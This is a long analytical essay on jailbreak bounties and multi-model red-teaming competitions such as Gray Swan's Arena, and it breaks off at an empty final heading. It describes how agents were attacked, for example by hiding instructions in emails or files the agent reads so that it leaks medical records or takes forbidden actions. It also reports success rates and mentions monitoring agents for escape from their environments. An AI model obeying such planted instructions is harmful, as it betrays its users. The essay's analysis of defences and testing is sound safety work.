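| Anthropic's security bounty | Current policy May 2026 | Anyone not under US sanctions or living in a sanctioned country | Pays for software flaws; jailbreaks excluded | Silence until Anthropic gives written confirmation |

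A stranger can earn money from these companies by finding a software flaw, but needs prior approval to earn any by finding a jailbreak. The Forum essay argues that companies should pay anyone who gets seriously dangerous information out of a model. A narrow scope with preset questions would mostly resolve an objection companies could raise, that a public offer would bring many reports about rude language and very few about weapons.

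### Why do companies vet the participants?

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was limiting entry so that it could give participants timely feedback. In its announcements, OpenAI asks for experience in red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, but doesn't explain why it turns other people away. The other reasons for limiting entry are inferences.

One likely reason is that a successful attack on a live product is more dangerous, so the company has more reason to want the attackers' names and signatures. OpenAI's 2025 bounties covered models it had already released, so a winning prompt would have worked on a widely used product. Anthropic's demo, by contrast, was separate from its live service, and its 2024 and May 2025 bounties tested classifiers it hadn't yet deployed.

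The test questions are another reason to restrict what participants may disclose. If thousands of people see the questions, some will post them, and the company will then have to write new ones. Anyone reading them would also learn what the company worries about most. Anthropic dealt with this in 2024 by choosing questions that were safe to circulate, but doing so limits what a contest can test.

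Vetting also helps a company tell which accounts belong to participants. Otherwise, people who attack a live chatbot for weeks will look just like the users its monitoring is meant to catch. OpenAI requires participants to have existing ChatGPT accounts, which would let it recognise them, though it hasn't said that this is the purpose.

A less flattering possibility is that companies keep bounties private to avoid bad publicity. Anthropic got a good deal of press, some of it unfavourable, when people beat its public demo. If a safeguard fails in a private bounty, the company can repair it before the public hears. This protects users as well as the company's reputation, so the arrangement isn't evidence of which the company cared about more.

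Both companies had been vetting their jailbreak hunters for months before AI-written reports began to swamp public bounty programmes in February 2026. The cost of handling those reports therefore can't be the original reason for vetting, though people in the bounty business would probably give that explanation first. It may well be a reason for not opening up now.

Vetting makes companies miss talented people who have no credentials to put on an application. People can learn jailbreaking at home, and many who post jailbreaks online do it for fun. The Forum essay suggests giving such people a practice environment with no sensitive information, where they could test and explain their methods, perhaps with a language model grading the results. Anthropic took a step in this direction in its 2024 selection by having Claude score written answers, and it admitted some keen beginners. An application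 based on affiliation and experience, like OpenAI's, favours people who already have a career.

### What participants may tell

OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for the 2025 and GPT-5.5 bounties covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications with the company. The announcements give no end date for it. On those terms, a participant couldn't publish a successful jailbreak even after OpenAI had fixed it, and couldn't report a month of failed attempts, which would also be useful to outsiders.

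The rule about findings matters most when a jailbreak also works on other companies' models, as some universal jailbreaks do. A participant who noticed this would seem to need OpenAI's permission before warning Google or Anthropic. Otherwise, the warning would depend on OpenAI choosing to pass it on.

People who find ordinary software flaws get better terms. OpenAI (2025) asks them to keep quiet while it works on a fix, then agrees a disclosure timetable with them and credits them by name if they wish. Some flaws also get a CVE number, which identifies them in the industry's public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this policy, so they don't get an entry that a customer or rival could look up.

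Anthropic asks researchers in its security bounty not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until it confirms in writing that they may, and it sets itself no deadline for doing so. Meanwhile, it can share the details with third parties. These terms are stricter than the company's statement that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. Anthropic also promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations, a freedom that OpenAI's biology testers seem to lack.

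Secrecy also affects a jailbreak's severity rating. Anthropic's draft severity scale from July 2026 gives a jailbreak zero points for discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. The reporter's silence doesn't make anyone else less likely to find the same technique, though it's reasonable to worry less about one that only one honest person knows. The scale does give full marks to any technique so easy to find that it might as well be public. But a moderately difficult one could score zero while a trusted researcher kept it confidential, then get full marks once it became public, with no change in the model. Anthropic can partly correct for this by raising the final rating at its discretion.

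### What a safe harbour promises

Anthropic's security bounty policy makes a typical promise not to take legal action against researchers who make a good-faith effort to find and disclose vulnerabilities within its rules. Researchers must test only to find and report flaws, go no further than needed to prove a flaw exists, keep none of the data they come across, and stay out of other people's accounts. They may not demand payment as a condition of telling Anthropic what they found.

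The promise has several gaps for someone who studies jailbreaks. It applies to research that follows the policy, and the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. A person who emails a jailbreak to the address Anthropic provides is doing what the company asks, but can't be sure the promise covers the testing that produced it. The safe harbour clause also deals only with legal action. It doesn't mention account bans, which are much more likely and may cut researchers off from the system they study.

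Anthropic also decides "in our sole determination" whether somebody acted in good faith. Most companies would want to keep that power, because a thief could otherwise claim to have been doing research. But it makes the promise least reliable for researchers who have embarrassed the company, who need it most.

The law adds further uncertainty, because a company can promise only what it will do itself and can't bind prosecutors or the other businesses whose services an AI agent may use during a test. OpenAI therefore tells people who test agents' connections to outside tools that they must obey those third parties' terms. Anthropic requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws. This is slightly circular, since many researchers want a safe harbour because they aren't sure what the law allows. Liability under the main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act,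 depends on whether a person had authorisation to use a computer. A jailbreaker usually has a valid account and is breaking the terms of use, which differs from the break-ins that the law most obviously covers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore seem right to doubt that existing promises clearly cover this work, at least for people outside the private programmes. A better promise would explicitly cover jailbreak research, protect researchers' accounts as well as rule out lawsuits, and let someone outside the company decide disputed cases. The first two would be fairly easy for a developer to offer if it limited them to researchers who registered beforehand. An outside judge would be harder to accept, because the developer would have to tolerate some people it considered dangerous.

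### The flood of AI-written reports

Reviewing the reports that these invitations bring in became much harder in 2026. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) describes the change at HackerOne, where Lee is head of operations. Until January, people wrote the reports. In February, new AI models and tools arrived, and the number of reports soon more than doubled. In the third quarter, HackerOne received 130% more reports than a year earlier.

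Some of the new reports are good, but others are duplicates or describe flaws that nobody can reproduce. Public programmes have had more trouble than private ones because anyone can point a tool at them. Programmes that cover open-source code have had the most, since many people run similar tools over the same files and find the same things.

An analyst can spend hours dismissing a bad report that took almost no effort to produce. The software company Elastic used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year and saw a huge increase in AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026. Its analysts spend most of their time on reports that they close without finding a flaw to fix.

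Splunk, which makes security software, reports that Superthread closed its bounty programme, Winston AI temporarily closed its public one, and curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its paid bounty. Splunk cautions that the growth in reports doesn't prove AI caused every increase, but the timing at HackerOne makes AI the likely cause of most of it.

HackerOne responded partly by using AI itself. Its software agents now handle close to half of all reports, closing spam, duplicates and other clear cases, and a person reviews the decision if the researcher objects. Lee says the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler decisions. HackerOne sells this service, so it has an interest in making that claim, but the backlog figures are encouraging. In October it was processing reports at about 2.4 times the rate of a year earlier, which roughly matches the growth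 in volume.

Developers have also changed the incentives they offer. Anthropic requires a working demonstration of every flaw and reserves the right to close reports that are theoretical or false alarms if a scanner or an AI produced them. It pays only the first person to report a flaw, and only once for several flaws with the same cause. Unlike curl, OpenAI raised its payments, with a bonus for high-quality reports. That should reward careful people, but it also gives others more reason to generate reports in bulk in the hope that one is paid, so it depends on OpenAI being able to reject bad reports with little effort.

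These figures mostly concern software flaws, and jailbreak bounties may be easier to protect. OpenAI's biology testers have to get the model to answer a fixed set of questions, starting from a clean chat. A reviewer can paste in the prompt, run it, and see whether the model answers, and software can do most of this checking. An open channel for any worrying behaviour takes much more work to run, because someone has to decide how harmful each new example is. In the Fable 5 channel, for example, an expert may have to work out whether a piece of code would help an attacker at all.

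Since the summer of 2026, HackerOne has also required people to verify their identity before submitting to a bounty programme, which makes its public bounties a little more like the private ones. A separate class of programme for reporting vulnerabilities remains open to everyone. The check does little to stop determined troublemakers who are willing to show identification, but it makes it harder for banned people to return under a new name. It also excludes people who will only work anonymously, and some well-known jailbreakers publish under pseudonyms.

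## What do competitions against many models at once show?

A developer that tests only its own safeguards can't tell whether they are stronger than a rival's. Comparing companies' bounties doesn't help much, because each company chooses its own questions, attackers and grading method. A third-party competition has the same people attempt the same tasks against many developers' models. The red-team challenges that began at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023 are an earlier example, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues cite in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026).

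### How a competition works

Most of the published evidence comes from Gray Swan's Arena. The targets are now mostly agents, which can use tools such as email or a payment system. For each scenario, the organisers write a job for the agent, the rules it should follow, a set of simulated tools and a harmful outcome that participants try to cause. In one scenario, the agent is a clerk with access to a hundred patients' medical records, and the participant has to get it to reveal someone else's records.

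Participants don't know which model they are attacking. In a contest that Gray Swan held in late 2025, the platform gave the models random names, different for each participant, and listed them alphabetically by those names. The first model on the list was the default choice, so the default was effectively random too. If participants had known which model was which, many might have attacked the most famous one or the one with the weakest reputation.

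Software does most of the judging. In the late 2025 contest, a program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final message hid this from the user. An attack that the user would notice at once didn't count.

In an earlier contest, participants who disagreed with the automatic judge could appeal to human experts from Britain's AI Security Institute. Appeals mostly correct cases where the judge marked a successful attack as a failure, since participants have no reason to contest a mistake in their favour. The published success counts probably include some attacks that a person would have rejected. The organisers later used a stricter automatic judge to filter attacks for a benchmark.

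### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

That earlier contest was the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others sponsored it. Gray Swan (2025) announced on 2 April that the US government's AI safety institute had joined as a second judge.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) is the main account of such a competition. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models, some of them unreleased. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios and released them in four weekly waves. The scenarios covered leaks of private information, forbidden actions, prohibited content, and agents adopting goals that conflicted with their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

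The prizes totaled $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack. Most of the money went to people for the number of their successful attacks, for speed, or for being first to break a model. Gray Swan also paid $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers who succeeded. It offered the ten people with the most successes fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute.

Another $10,000 went to people who found cases of a model refusing too much. This was sensible, because otherwise a model that refused everything would have looked safest.

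Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives a success rate of about 3.4%. The paper reports 12.7% because it divides by user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts. Similarly, the 8,648 successes in the late 2025 contest were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the attempts that participants submitted for judging.

Participants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid instructions in material the agent would read, but in 5.7% when they attacked through the chat. Safeguards that work well against a malicious user may therefore protect an innocent user much less when their agent opens a malicious email.

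### How can a 3% success rate break every model?

All 22 models failed repeatedly, and on every behaviour the organisers had targeted. This is compatible with a low success rate because participants could keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At a success rate of 3.4% per attempt, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts and a 97% chance within 100. The contest allowed far more attempts. Its 968 combinations of model and scenario averaged about 1,860 attempts each, of which about 64 succeeded.

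Real attempts aren't independent, however, and successes tend to cluster. In the late 2025 contest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate of any model, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. The attempts covered 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 each. If attempts and successes had been spread evenly, the formula predicts that participants would have broken the model in about 30 scenarios, but they broke it in only 13. The model was probably much weaker in some scenarios than in others, though participants may also have concentrated on the ones where they were making progress. A list of those 13 scenarios would be more useful to Anthropic than the overall rate.

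In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, researchers also replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours after one try per behaviour, and most models did so on nearly all of them within ten tries. These attacks had already worked at least once, so the results suggest what someone could do with a good collection of other people's attacks, but not how long a newcomer would need to succeed.

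### What does comparing models add?

Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others. In the late 2025 contest, 464 participants attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed in every scenario. Dziemian and colleagues found that most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, so the gap probably wasn't due to some models getting more attention.

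The gap between the most and least vulnerable models hadn't narrowed a year later. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports attack success rates for 24 models in a November 2026 contest, from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The scenarios and attackers had changed, so these figures can't show whether models in general had become safer.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge and found only a weak correlation (−0.31), which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores on that test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than capability, as the spring contest also suggested.

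Competitions can also show whether an attack on one company's model works on another's. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, of which there were only 44, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, helped with the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights this asymmetry.

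Attacks on the strongest model are therefore the ones that other developers most need to see. But Gray Swan gave each participating developer only the attacks on its own models and on models with published weights, while the British and American institutes received every attack. A company with a weak closed model would not automatically learn of an attack that had beaten a stronger competitor, even if the same attack would work on its own product. The restriction does limit how many organizations have the most widely useful attacks.

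Gray Swan isn't fully independent of the companies it ranks. They pay it to test their models, they sponsor its contests, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the paper's co-authors. But the random names and the automatic check of the agent's actions leave less room for favouritism, and the paper reports successful attacks on every sponsor's models.

Models can also be compared without a contest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, describes tests of four models under identical conditions. The testers estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Cost is easier to interpret than a contest's success rate, which falls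 when beginners make many hopeless attempts. But a contest brings in many more people, who may think of attacks that one organisation's testers would not.

### How much do layered defences help?

In September 2025, HackerOne and Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, held a ten-day capture-the-flag contest that compared defences of different difficulty instead of different developers. Players proved they had beaten a task by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that 504 people registered and 217 were active. About 98% of the active players solved the first of the 11 tasks, and about 34% solved the last, which used several layers of protection to guard private staff reviews.

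The 98% is high partly because players counted as active only if they had solved at least one task. Only 42% of everyone who registered solved the first one. The 34% understates success on the last task, because 47 active players never tried it. Of the 170 who did, 74 succeeded, or 44%.

Layers reduce the number of people who get through, even when each layer is weak. If a task had three independent layers and 70% of players could beat each one, only 34% would beat all three. In practice, people who beat one layer are often more likely to beat the next, because the same skills help with several layers. Consistent with this, all but one of the people who solved the last task had solved at least nine of the others.

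The event isn't a clean test of layering, because the last task was also the only one that the organisers rated above "easy" and may have been harder for other reasons. Some teams solved it without using a feature that the designers had expected them to need, and a layer doesn't stop an attacker who finds a way around it.

Stopping two-thirds of skilled attackers is useful to a developer if the rest have to work slowly and risk losing their accounts, but much less useful if one of the successful attackers can publish the method. Bozdemir and colleagues correctly conclude that layered protections still frustrate skilled players, though 74 of those players got through in ten days.

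### How the instructions shape the findings

Participants look mainly for what the organisers ask them to find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this effect. They reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions that ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some defined harm in detail, while others didn't define it.

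They then had a language model rewrite the instructions from five real exercises, including ones from Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute. Each new version named one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. The same AI attacker followed each set against five models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

The kind of harm attackers asked for affected their success nearly as much as which model they attacked. Changing the kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, while changing the model changed them by about 1.31. If the success rate started at 17%, roughly the average, a factor of 1.24 would raise it to about 20% and a factor of 1.31 to about 21%.

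Instructions that included examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm had a success rate of 15.1%, compared with 18.7% for those that didn't. This evidence is weaker because the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which also differed in other ways.

No people took part in these simulations. Human contestants have their own habits and might pay less attention to the wording, or they might follow it more closely because their prize depends on it. The basic point still applies to the Arena, because participants earned money by bringing about the listed outcomes and had little reason to look for anything else. They probably wouldn't have found a serious fault outside the 44 scenarios.

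Giving every model's attackers the same instructions makes a ranking fairer, but the choice of instructions can still favor some models. In the simulations, naming a specific physical harm instead of physical harm in general reduced the attackers' success rate from 13.9% to about 5% on GLM-5.2, a well-guarded model, but only from 14.6% to 12.5% across all five models. A contest with very specific goals could therefore make some models look better than a contest with broad goals would.

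### The limits of simulated settings

Contestants had several advantages over real attackers. In the late 2025 contest, they could read the agent's conversation with its user up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew which action they had to trigger. Someone planting instructions on a real web page would usually have to guess both. Contestants also got immediate feedback, as the entrants in Anthropic's demo did.

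Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, since participants couldn't adapt their attack as a conversation went on. Attackers who could adapt might succeed more often. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models to compare them with models that lack it, which may have made some of them easier to attack. When the researchers replayed old attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

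A scenario's realism may also affect how often attacks succeed. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time in the coding scenarios, which the organisers built partly from records of real coding sessions, and 4.8% of the time in the other scenarios where agents used software tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the realistic material looked more like what the models had seen in safety training. If so, simulations could make agents seem easier to attack than they are in ordinary use. Another possible explanation is that coding agents are harder to attack.

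Even a low rate can matter in real use, since a single agent may read thousands of emails and web pages a day.

### The relaunched Arena and its attackers

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026, partly in response to the shift from chatbots to agents. The $300,000 opening contest had new scenarios each week until 2 November. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that participants attacked production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in a real product. This addressed one weakness of the earlier contests. The report calls the contest the largest and most realistic of its kind, though Reflection was a sponsor and had developed one of the targets.

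More realistic agents also bring more risk. Gray Swan and outside testers check whether an agent can escape from the simulated environment, and the company monitors the agents during the contest. According to Kahn, the rules require a human participant to operate each agent under test. If a participant ignores a misbehaving agent, Gray Swan bars them from that contest and later ones. Requiring a human operator also limits how much participants can automate, so the amount of testing still depends on how many people are willing to do it.

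Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. When the Arena opened in September 2024, contestants broke some Chinese open models within minutes and could usually break OpenAI's and Anthropic's within about a day. The most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Setting up an attack on an agent now takes more technical knowledge. Gray Swan told entrants to its *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025), a $100,000 contest to break into computer networks with coding agents, that traditional hacking skills would matter as much as AI skills. Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience.

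The size of the pool depends greatly on whom one counts.

| Who is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| People in the Arena, according to Gray Swan's marketing | Over 23,000 |
| Members of the Arena's Discord chat group | About 15,000 |
| Participants in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 |
| Participants in the indirect prompt injection contest, late 2025 | 464 |

The marketing figure comes from Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*. Fredrikson said the Discord group hasn't shrunk but would have without a lot of work by the company. The second contest drew 464 participants, down from almost 2,000, but it was also shorter and had much less prize money, so the fall isn't good evidence that the pool is shrinking. Prize money came to about $86 per participant in both contests, which suggests turnout may depend largely on the size of the prizes.

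An even smaller group produces many of the most important findings. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. The largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A different person was responsible for each of the first four families. If the person behind the largest had not taken part, the contest might have missed it, and several models would have looked safer than they were.

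## What does it prove if nobody breaks the safeguard?

A weak safeguard can survive a contest if the one person who could have beaten it doesn't enter. Cryptographers argued about this long before chatbots existed, because companies would offer a prize for breaking their cipher or firewall and then cite the unclaimed prize as proof that the product was secure.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998), in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, called such contests a terrible way to demonstrate security. He imagined offering $10,000 to the first person to break into his house and steal a book. If nobody has taken the book by the deadline, perhaps no competent burglar heard about the offer or had time to try. Somebody may have found another way to rob him, such as forging the title to the house. Or a burglar may have got in, looked around, and decided to come back when the house held something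 worth more than the prize.

Schneier objected to the rules of these contests, the people who enter them and the size of the prizes. He also thought a contest was no substitute for years of published analysis. Anthropic's bounties address some of these complaints better than others.

### Do the rules let a good attack win?

Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the secret key. They also value many kinds of result, from a complete break to a theoretical weakness that nobody can yet exploit. Schneier complained that most contests hide the design and recognise only one kind of success. In the mid-1980s, the designers of the FEAL cipher published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to recover the text. Nobody won the prize, even though cryptographers have broken FEAL repeatedly and everyone agrees that it was badly flawed.

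The messaging service Telegram ran a fairer contest from December 2013. It offered $200,000 to anyone who could extract a secret email address from the encrypted messages one account sent another each day. According to Telegram's *Security Contest Winter 2013-2014 FAQ*, entrants had the app's source code, a description of the encryption and a live record of the traffic.

Within days, a user of a Russian programming site found a serious flaw that would have let anyone who controlled Telegram's server read "secret chats", which only the two participants should be able to read. The discovery couldn't win the contest, which asked entrants to read the traffic as outsiders. Telegram's *Crowdsourcing a More Secure Future* (2013) announced a $100,000 reward for it anyway, but called the threat theoretical because the company had always controlled its own server. In *The Most Backdoor-Looking Bug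 I've Ever Seen*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda considers that version of the encryption "completely broken".

Telegram raised the prize to $300,000 for a later contest and let contestants act as the server. Telegram's *Crypto Contest Ends* (2015) reported that nobody had won by February 2015. That spring, Jakobsen and Orlandi of Aarhus University audited the app's code. *On the CCA (in)security of MTProto* showed that the encryption failed a standard definition of security, because an attacker could alter an encrypted message without changing the text it decrypted to. Jakobsen and Orlandi stressed that they saw no way to use this to read anyone's messages. Orlandi told Defense One (2016) that most attacks start out as theoretical and that developers dismiss them as irrelevant. A prize for reading a message gives nobody a reason to report such a weakness.

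The first contest therefore helped Telegram find and fix a serious flaw, but the unclaimed prizes were poor evidence that no other serious flaws remained. In its FAQ, Telegram had promised only "indirect evidence" that decrypting its traffic was hard.

Anthropic's 2024 bounty had better rules than either of these. The company paid for partial successes and told participants how the system was arranged. However, participants could only send messages and see what came back, so they couldn't inspect the classifiers. For security reasons, Anthropic also left some details of how it built them out of its paper. These limits are reasonable if the worry is about ordinary users, who can't inspect the classifiers either. But the result doesn't show whether the safeguard would stop an attacker who has stolen the classifiers and can practise on them in private.

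### Do skilled people enter, and is it worth their time?

Schneier asked whether ten people who each spend 100 hours on a contest have done 1,000 hours of analysis. They may all have tried the same things or had no relevant skill. Anthropic can partly answer this because it can see every attempt. In its later rounds, it counted messages only from users whom the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time, since others might have been using the access for something else. Even so, the total hours can overstate how much was learned if many people spent their time on the same well-known trick.

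Schneier valued a competent cryptanalyst's time at a conservative $125 an hour. At that rate, a $10,000 prize paid for two weeks of work, which he thought wasn't enough even to dig through the code. Anthropic's top reward of $15,000 in 2024 would pay for three weeks, its later $35,000 for seven, and OpenAI's $50,000 for ten. Prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so half those times would be more realistic. The expert also might not win, and with a one-in-five chance, a $35,000 reward is worth $7,000 on average.

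Jailbreaking can be much quicker than breaking a cipher, though. In a later bounty, participants found four jailbreaks that got past an older version of the classifiers and drew answers to every question at the half-detail threshold. They reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. A reward of $25,000 or more is good pay for that time, at least for those who succeed.

Anthropic also added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of the detail an unguarded model would give, so participants no longer had a reason to stop at half the detail. At the same time, it moved money from partial successes to universal jailbreaks, which gives people more reason to look for the most dangerous attacks but less reason to report the gaps that Willison thought should count.

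### Is there any substitute for years of analysis?

Schneier judged a system's trustworthiness by how much analysis it had received. People trusted the established ciphers because experts had attacked them for years and published what they found. The experts chose these ciphers because they were interesting or widely used, and no prize was offered. By contrast, experts broke several secret designs, including one that protected DVDs, within months of their disclosure. Some of these designs had been in wide use for years, but few academics wanted to do the tedious work of reconstructing them. Schneier noted that military codebreakers are willing to do that work.

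His own company offered $10,000 for the best criticism of its cipher, Twofish, whatever that criticism was. Tech.eu's *Cracking contest* made a similar case against Telegram's first contest, calling for more collaboration and open research instead of more code-breaking prizes.

Anthropic published a long account of its 2024 bounty, including how many reports succeeded on each question. OpenAI's biology testers can't publish even their failures, so outsiders would learn almost nothing from an unclaimed prize there. But AI safeguards can't get decades of analysis, because developers replace them too quickly. Anthropic's January 2026 paper compares four versions of its classifiers, and each new version starts with little testing of its own. A bounty may be the best way to get a few thousand hours of testing before the next version arrives.

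Schneier made an exception for the challenges set by RSA Security, whose encryption depends on the difficulty of splitting large numbers into their prime factors. According to Scientific American, the company published a list of increasingly large numbers in 1991 and offered cash for factoring them. Schneier thought these contests worked because researchers already wanted to factor large numbers. Anyone could also see how far they had got by comparing the largest number factored with the smallest that remained. One 260-digit number was not factored until September 2026, 35 years after the list was published.

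Jailbreak contests have no scale for measuring difficulty. Anthropic's results for each question are a rough substitute, but nobody knows how much harder the hardest question is than the easiest.

### How much do 4,720 hours show?

The 2024 bounty produced no universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours. Suppose that successes arrive at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is

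e^(−λT).

A cautious analyst wants the highest rate at which a run of no successes would still happen 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the upper limit is

λ = 3/T.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 4,720 hours, it gives an upper limit of about one success per 1,570 hours. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

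| What one counts | Successes | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 bounty, central estimate of 4,720 hours | 0 | One per 1,570 hours |
| 2024 bounty, low estimate of 3,242 hours | 0 | One per 1,080 hours |
| 2024 bounty, 4,720 hours, including the report that exploited a software fault | 1 | One per 1,000 hours |
| Anthropic's newest classifiers in January 2026, 1,736 hours | 0 | One per 580 hours |

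With one success, as in the third row, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

Anthropic considers the classifiers in the last row its strongest. Their limit is weaker only because the test was shorter.

One success per 1,570 hours would mean about nine months of full-time work for one person, or four weeks for a team of ten. That would discourage most amateurs, but a well-funded group could afford it. Partial success was much more common, with nine reports succeeding on more than six of the ten questions, or one per 520 hours.

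### Why the calculation may mislead

The rule of three treats every hour of attack as equally likely to succeed, but attackers' skills vary widely. The four later jailbreaks that took 27 hours each came from a much larger pool of people, most of whom found nothing comparable. So a limit of one success per 1,570 hours of combined effort doesn't mean that a highly skilled attacker would need that long.

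It may be better to count people. No success among 183 active participants, who spent an average of 26 hours each, is compatible with up to about one in 60 similar people being able to break the system in that time. Among a thousand such people, as many as 16 could succeed.

Both calculations also assume that future attackers will resemble past ones and that the system will stay the same. But new techniques spread, and better software lets one person make more attempts in an hour. If the developer changes the classifier, the model behind it or the software around them, the earlier hours of testing were spent on a different system from the one now on sale. An update may well make the system safer, but the earlier test can't show that.

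The public demo of February 2025 is at best a weak check on the calculation. It produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, well within the limit of one per 1,570. But the demo had different classifiers, questions and entry rules, and gave people faster feedback. Some of these changes made success easier and others may have made it harder, so the two results could agree by coincidence. The rate also depends on whose hours are counted, and falls to less than one per 10,000 hours if everyone who tried the demo is included.

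### The experts outside the bounty

Better evidence comes from a footnote in Anthropic's January 2026 paper. Bounty participants attacked an intermediate version of the new classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets answers to all the questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. According to the footnote, expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

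So different attackers got opposite results against the same system. A rule-of-three limit based on the bounty might have been accurate for its participants but quite wrong for these experts.

The footnote doesn't give the number of experts, the hours they worked or the level of detail in the answers they obtained, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. It also doesn't identify the experts. The paper thanks the British and American government institutes and FAR.AI for testing various versions, but doesn't connect any of them with this finding. The experts may have worked much longer than the bounty participants. That would make the result less surprising, but a determined attacker could also work longer.

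The finding concerns an intermediate version. The final version combines a check of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, with a separate classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final version as having "no universal jailbreak yet discovered" and acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Both statements are reasonable, but the announcement leaves out the experts' success against the intermediate version, which somebody deciding how much to trust the final one would want to know about.

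### Who stays away from bounties?

Secrecy agreements, vetting and uncertain pay keep some capable people away. Nobody has measured how many skilled attackers each of these removes.

People with bad intentions have a stronger reason to stay out of these challenges. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply to Schneier on a cryptography mailing list, argued that some contestants who succeed won't report it, because they could earn far more by waiting until the product ships and using what they know. Anthropic also scored applicants on ethics, which made the participants less like the attackers it worries about.

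Hiding a successful attack is harder in a chatbot contest than in most of the contests Schneier had in mind. Somebody can break a cipher at home without leaving a trace, but a jailbreak has to run on the developer's servers, so Anthropic could search its records for harmful answers that participants obtained and never reported. This search wouldn't catch an attacker who developed a method on another company's model and saved it for later.

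### Can a bounty measure effort instead?

A defender of bounties can accept most of these objections and reply that a bounty shows roughly how much effort an attack takes and was never meant to certify that a system is safe. Anthropic makes this kind of claim when it says that its classifiers may not stop every universal jailbreak, but that the ones that get through take far more effort to discover.

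Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* proposed measuring a product's security by what it costs to break into it. A company could offer a reward that changes over time and see when somebody claims it. If $50,000 stays unclaimed for a year while skilled people know about the offer and are free to try, finding a flaw probably costs them more than $50,000. Ozment, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that such a reward scheme is best understood as an auction and used auction theory to improve it, but found fundamental problems with the idea.

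Current AI bounties don't supply such a price, because the companies decide who may enter. Even in an open market, the reward would show only how much people willing to sell to the developer would accept. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of jailbreaking each model are closer to what Schechter wanted, but they depend on the skill of one group of testers.

Defenders can also point out, as Anthropic did about its demo, that real attackers have no grader. Anthropic gave later participants even more help, including old test questions and their scoring rubrics. A safeguard that withstands people with this much help is more impressive than one that withstands people without it. But this argument applies mainly to novices, and it doesn't make up for the absence of skilled attackers.

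### What may a company fairly claim?

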